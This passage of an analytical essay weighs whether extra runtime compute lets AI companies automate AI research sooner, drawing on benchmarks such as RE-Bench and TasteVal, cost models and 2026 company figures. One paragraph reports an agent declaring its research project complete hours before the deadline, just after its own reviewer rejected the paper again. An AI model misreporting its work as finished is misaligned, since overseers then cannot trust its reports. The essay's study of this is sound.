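This argument requires much less spare compute than Davidson's argument about the whole economy, because a company only has to multiply its own research staff. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that a user with only a few important tasks could run a model on them with 100,000 times the usual compute. He also warns that many methods stop improving well before that, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research.

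### Whether research improves with a larger budget

In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks, giving both the same time budgets. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but the test showed that an agent can outscore experts on a small budget and still fall behind them on a larger one. More hours allowed both more tokens and more experiments, so RE-Bench didn't separate the effect of runtime compute from that of experimental compute (the compute used to run the experiments).

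*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each run gets 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of calendar time. The eight tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

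Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the chip time to reach a comparable score. Among frontier models, this efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of chip time used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

These results measure experimental compute. The model had no token limit within the 120 hours, so the figure of 2.3 doesn't measure the effect of longer thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn tested that separately with an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, on six of the tasks. They ran it at low, medium and maximum effort, and in a fourth setup in which it had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished.

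Efficiency rose across the four settings. The fourth was 1.38 times as efficient as maximum effort for 53% more total cost, a gain equal to 1.4 months of progress at the recent pace. It was statistically indistinguishable from the newer Opus 5.5 but cost 42% more to run. This is the first step of the argument on a small scale, with an older model performing like its successor at a higher price. But the interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

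If each further 53% increase in cost gave the same improvement, a tenfold increase would be worth about 7.5 months of progress. That is a long extrapolation from one noisy step. The total cost also includes the chip and the coding agent, so the model's own runtime compute probably rose by more than 53%.

Other tests suggest that agents often fail to use their full budget. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long projects in which the agents left more than half of their token budgets unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. In one of the projects, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then never revised its approach in the remaining 110 hours. A developer can partly fix this with software that makes the agent continue, as Jaffe and Sherburn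 did, but continuing helps only if the agent has something useful left to try.

In *RSIGym* (2026), six agents had $500 per run to improve a small open model on five benchmarks. All six improved it on average. Opus 5.5 spent 83% of its budget and came second to Opus 5, which spent less. Because the agents run on different models, the ranking doesn't show how a larger budget would affect any one agent's results.

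| Test | What limited each run | Kind of compute measured |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Hours of work | Runtime and experimental compute together |
| *TasteVal*, main test | Chip hours and calendar time, with unlimited tokens | Experimental compute |
| *TasteVal*, effort test | The same limits, with four levels of reasoning | Runtime compute |
| *RSIGym* | Dollars | Neither separately |
| *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* | Tokens, outside compute and time | Neither, since the agents left much of the budget unused |

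Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives stronger evidence that spending on many agents can work. It describes a group of Claude agents that tried to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of compute. However, the human and AI budgets weren't equal, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

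### What an AI researcher can cost

AI researchers need the same chips as the experiments they propose, so the fair price of an AI researcher depends on the experiments it displaces. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × X^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and X is compute for research. If X covers only experiments, a 1% increase in labour helps as much as a 1.22% increase in experiments (0.55 ÷ 0.45). One more researcher is therefore worth about 1.22 × X ÷ L in compute.

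For a company with 2,000 researchers (a guess) and $12 billion a year of research compute (roughly Anthropic's R&D rate in the first half of 2026), an additional researcher is worth $7.3 million of compute a year, or about $29,000 per workday. Expensive internal use pays as long as the AI equivalent of one researcher costs less than that.

*TasteVal* gives a current price for comparison. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, presumably almost all of it salary. At $119 an hour, that implies about 75 hours of work. Jaffe and Sherburn put Opus 5.5's average cost at $282 per run, or roughly $30 for each expert workday it replaced. This includes model use at API prices, which may exceed a developer's own costs. But a developer short of chips gives up revenue when it uses them internally, so the API price is a reasonable measure.

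Suppose a future model could do the whole job of a researcher for the same $30 a workday. A weaker model could do it earlier with more runtime compute, at an r of 1.5. The table shows the best number of AI researchers for the company to run alongside its human staff, and how fast research would then go.

| Training compute missing (OOMs) | Cost per researcher workday | AI researchers | Share of research compute they use | Research speed |
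|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 | 880,000 | 55% | 20 times |
| 1 | $950 | 27,000 | 53% | 3.1 times |
| 1.5 | $5,300 | 4,000 | 45% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | $30,000 | none | 0% | unchanged |

The company gains a lot by automating research 1 OOM early but nothing by automating it 2 OOMs early, because in that case the chips are better used for experiments. With r at 1, however, making up for two missing OOMs would cost only $3,000 a workday, and research would still go about 1.8 times as fast.

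The starting price of $30 is probably too low, since *TasteVal* covers only part of a researcher's job. If the fully trained model cost $300 a workday, the practice would stop being worth its cost at 1.3 OOMs. The table's figures also depend on there being enough different work for thousands of copies, which makes the top row especially doubtful.

### Competition for chips

Research compute can move quickly between uses at OpenAI. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). When a company can reassign chips this readily, running an extra AI researcher takes compute from other work. OpenAI also lists compute as a constraint that may become more important as AI removes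 others.

In one week of July, 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to AI-driven research. If that figure covers only running the models and not the experiments they launched, it is far below the 45% to 55% in the table. This is most likely because Claude could not yet do the whole job, so running more copies would not have removed the human bottlenecks.

The competition is less severe if AI researchers choose better experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, using experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently would raise research speed by about 45%. This assumes that Opus 5.5's advantage over the experts on small tasks carries over to large ones, where companies run many experiments at once. A model could also save compute by predicting a result instead of running the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments and found that models have closed half the gap between repeating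 the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

### What developers already do

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of runtime compute a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, about a quarter of the break-even price in the example. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, although before June they had worked less in total than people did. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

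Anthropic's figures are similarly large. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that an internal model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true effect was somewhat smaller. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work by September.

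In a later outside check, METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

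Outsiders can verify little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies have given it access and tokens.

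Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more research compute for them, and that compute also speeds up progress. When he includes this effect, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. This is plausible under the formula, in which doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms. If AI supplied 80% of the extra labour, its share of the gain would be 44%.

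None of these accounts shows how much of the speed-up comes from using runtime compute in place of training compute. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview internally before its release, so part of their advantage came from having a better-trained model early. Early access automates research ahead of the public, but it doesn't replace any training compute. The large token bills suggest that heavy runtime use matters too. To separate the two effects, a company would have to report how well its researchers perform with the same model at different runtime budgets.

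The gap between the abilities of internal and public models may already matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure, so these models aren't an easy guide to internal ones.

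### Calendar time and parallel copies

A model has to write a long chain of reasoning one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, the 200,000 tokens that Jaffe and Sherburn required between experiments take about half an hour. Using 32 times as many would take 18 hours before each decision about what to do next, and using 1,000 times as many would take 23 days. Much of the half-hour adds no delay because the model can think while an experiment runs, but a 23-day wait would cancel the benefit of having the capability early.

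The company can run more copies instead, which works well when a problem divides into separate questions but less well when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster allows only more experiments per round. The AI Futures Model's discount for parallel labour reduces the 3.1-fold speed-up in the table to about 1.5-fold, unless Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 already includes such a discount.

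Human attention is another limit. Over the past six months at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. So running more agents at once requires either more people to steer them or agents that need less steering.

### Checking whether an idea worked

The agent teams that formalised mathematics could rely on a proof checker, but a research experiment returns a noisy score, so an agent that tries many ideas will sometimes get a good score by luck. If it tests 100 changes that make no real difference, the best one will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. To find out whether the improvement is real, the agent has to use experimental compute to repeat the experiment, because longer reasoning can't fully replace those repeats.

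In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this random variation in their first experiment and later discarded any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two Claude models became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. Much frontier research lacks a clear score, so the 2.3 for Opus 5.5 may be too high for ordinary work at an AI company.

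Choosing a research direction is even harder to check. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's research agents write. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher was about to take an unproductive detour and asked Claude models what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. The test favours the model because Anthropic chose moments when the human's choice could have been better.

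Novel ideas may matter less than this objection implies. None of 540 solutions by AI models in *TasteVal* had a component that was new to the literature, and none of the human experts' solutions did either. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a company could get a large speed-up from automated researchers with ordinary judgement, while people continued to choose the research directions.

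### Waiting for a better model

A developer could also wait a few months and get about the same result for less money. Opus 5.5 did about as well as the extended version of Opus 5.0 at a lower price, so any company that had spent months building special software for the older model would have wasted much of that effort.

When a finding is valuable, waiting for the next model costs more than using extra runtime compute now. A method that saves $120 million a year saves $10 million a month, so even a delay of 1.4 months costs $14 million. A developer should therefore use extra runtime compute now on questions whose answers it can apply widely, and leave routine work for the next model. This is hard to do because developers seldom know in advance which questions will lead to such a method.

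### How much earlier

The time gained is the exchange range, in OOMs of training compute, divided by the yearly growth of effective training compute, also in OOMs. Physical training compute grows fivefold a year by Epoch AI's figure, and algorithms add a 2.5-fold yearly gain by Tadepalli's, so effective compute grows about 12-fold, or 1.1 OOMs, a year. If AI has already doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, effective compute grows about 31-fold a year.

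| Exchange range (OOMs of training) | Physical compute only, 5-fold a year | Effective compute, 12-fold a year | Effective compute, 31-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 34 months | 22 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 52 months | 33 months | 24 months |

The entry for 1 OOM at 12-fold growth is the best supported. Measurements on language models show savings of little more than 1 OOM, and in the worked example the practice stops being worthwhile at 2 OOMs. Developers already sell their models at high effort settings, so public products use part of this range. If those settings account for half an OOM, a company's internal lead from the exchange shrinks to between five and six months.

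Two other methods give similar estimates for ten times the spending. The extrapolation from *TasteVal* gives 7.5 months. Ord's rule of thumb in his essay for Forethought counts each OOM of runtime compute as 0.7 OOMs of pre-training, which is worth about 8 months at 12-fold annual growth. Both estimates assume the gains continue at the same rate across the whole tenfold increase.

Automating AI research early could also speed up the arrival of a model that can do the same research with less runtime compute. If the early AI researchers tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, as in the row for 1 OOM in the cost table, effective compute would grow about 78-fold a year, and the missing OOM would arrive in about 6 months instead of 11. This is an upper estimate of the speedup, because it assumes physical training compute keeps growing at its usual pace even though the AI researchers would be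 using half of the research chips.

Whether expensive internal use automates AI research earlier depends most on whether a given model's research keeps improving as its runtime budget grows. Developers have the money and already spend heavily on agents. Each OOM of training compute that runtime compute can replace would bring automation forward by 11 months at the current pace, but if research quality levels off early, no runtime budget will bring it forward. Saving 1 OOM of training compute at an r of 1.5 takes 32 times the runtime compute, while the *TasteVal* test raised total cost only 53% above that of the model's maximum effort setting.
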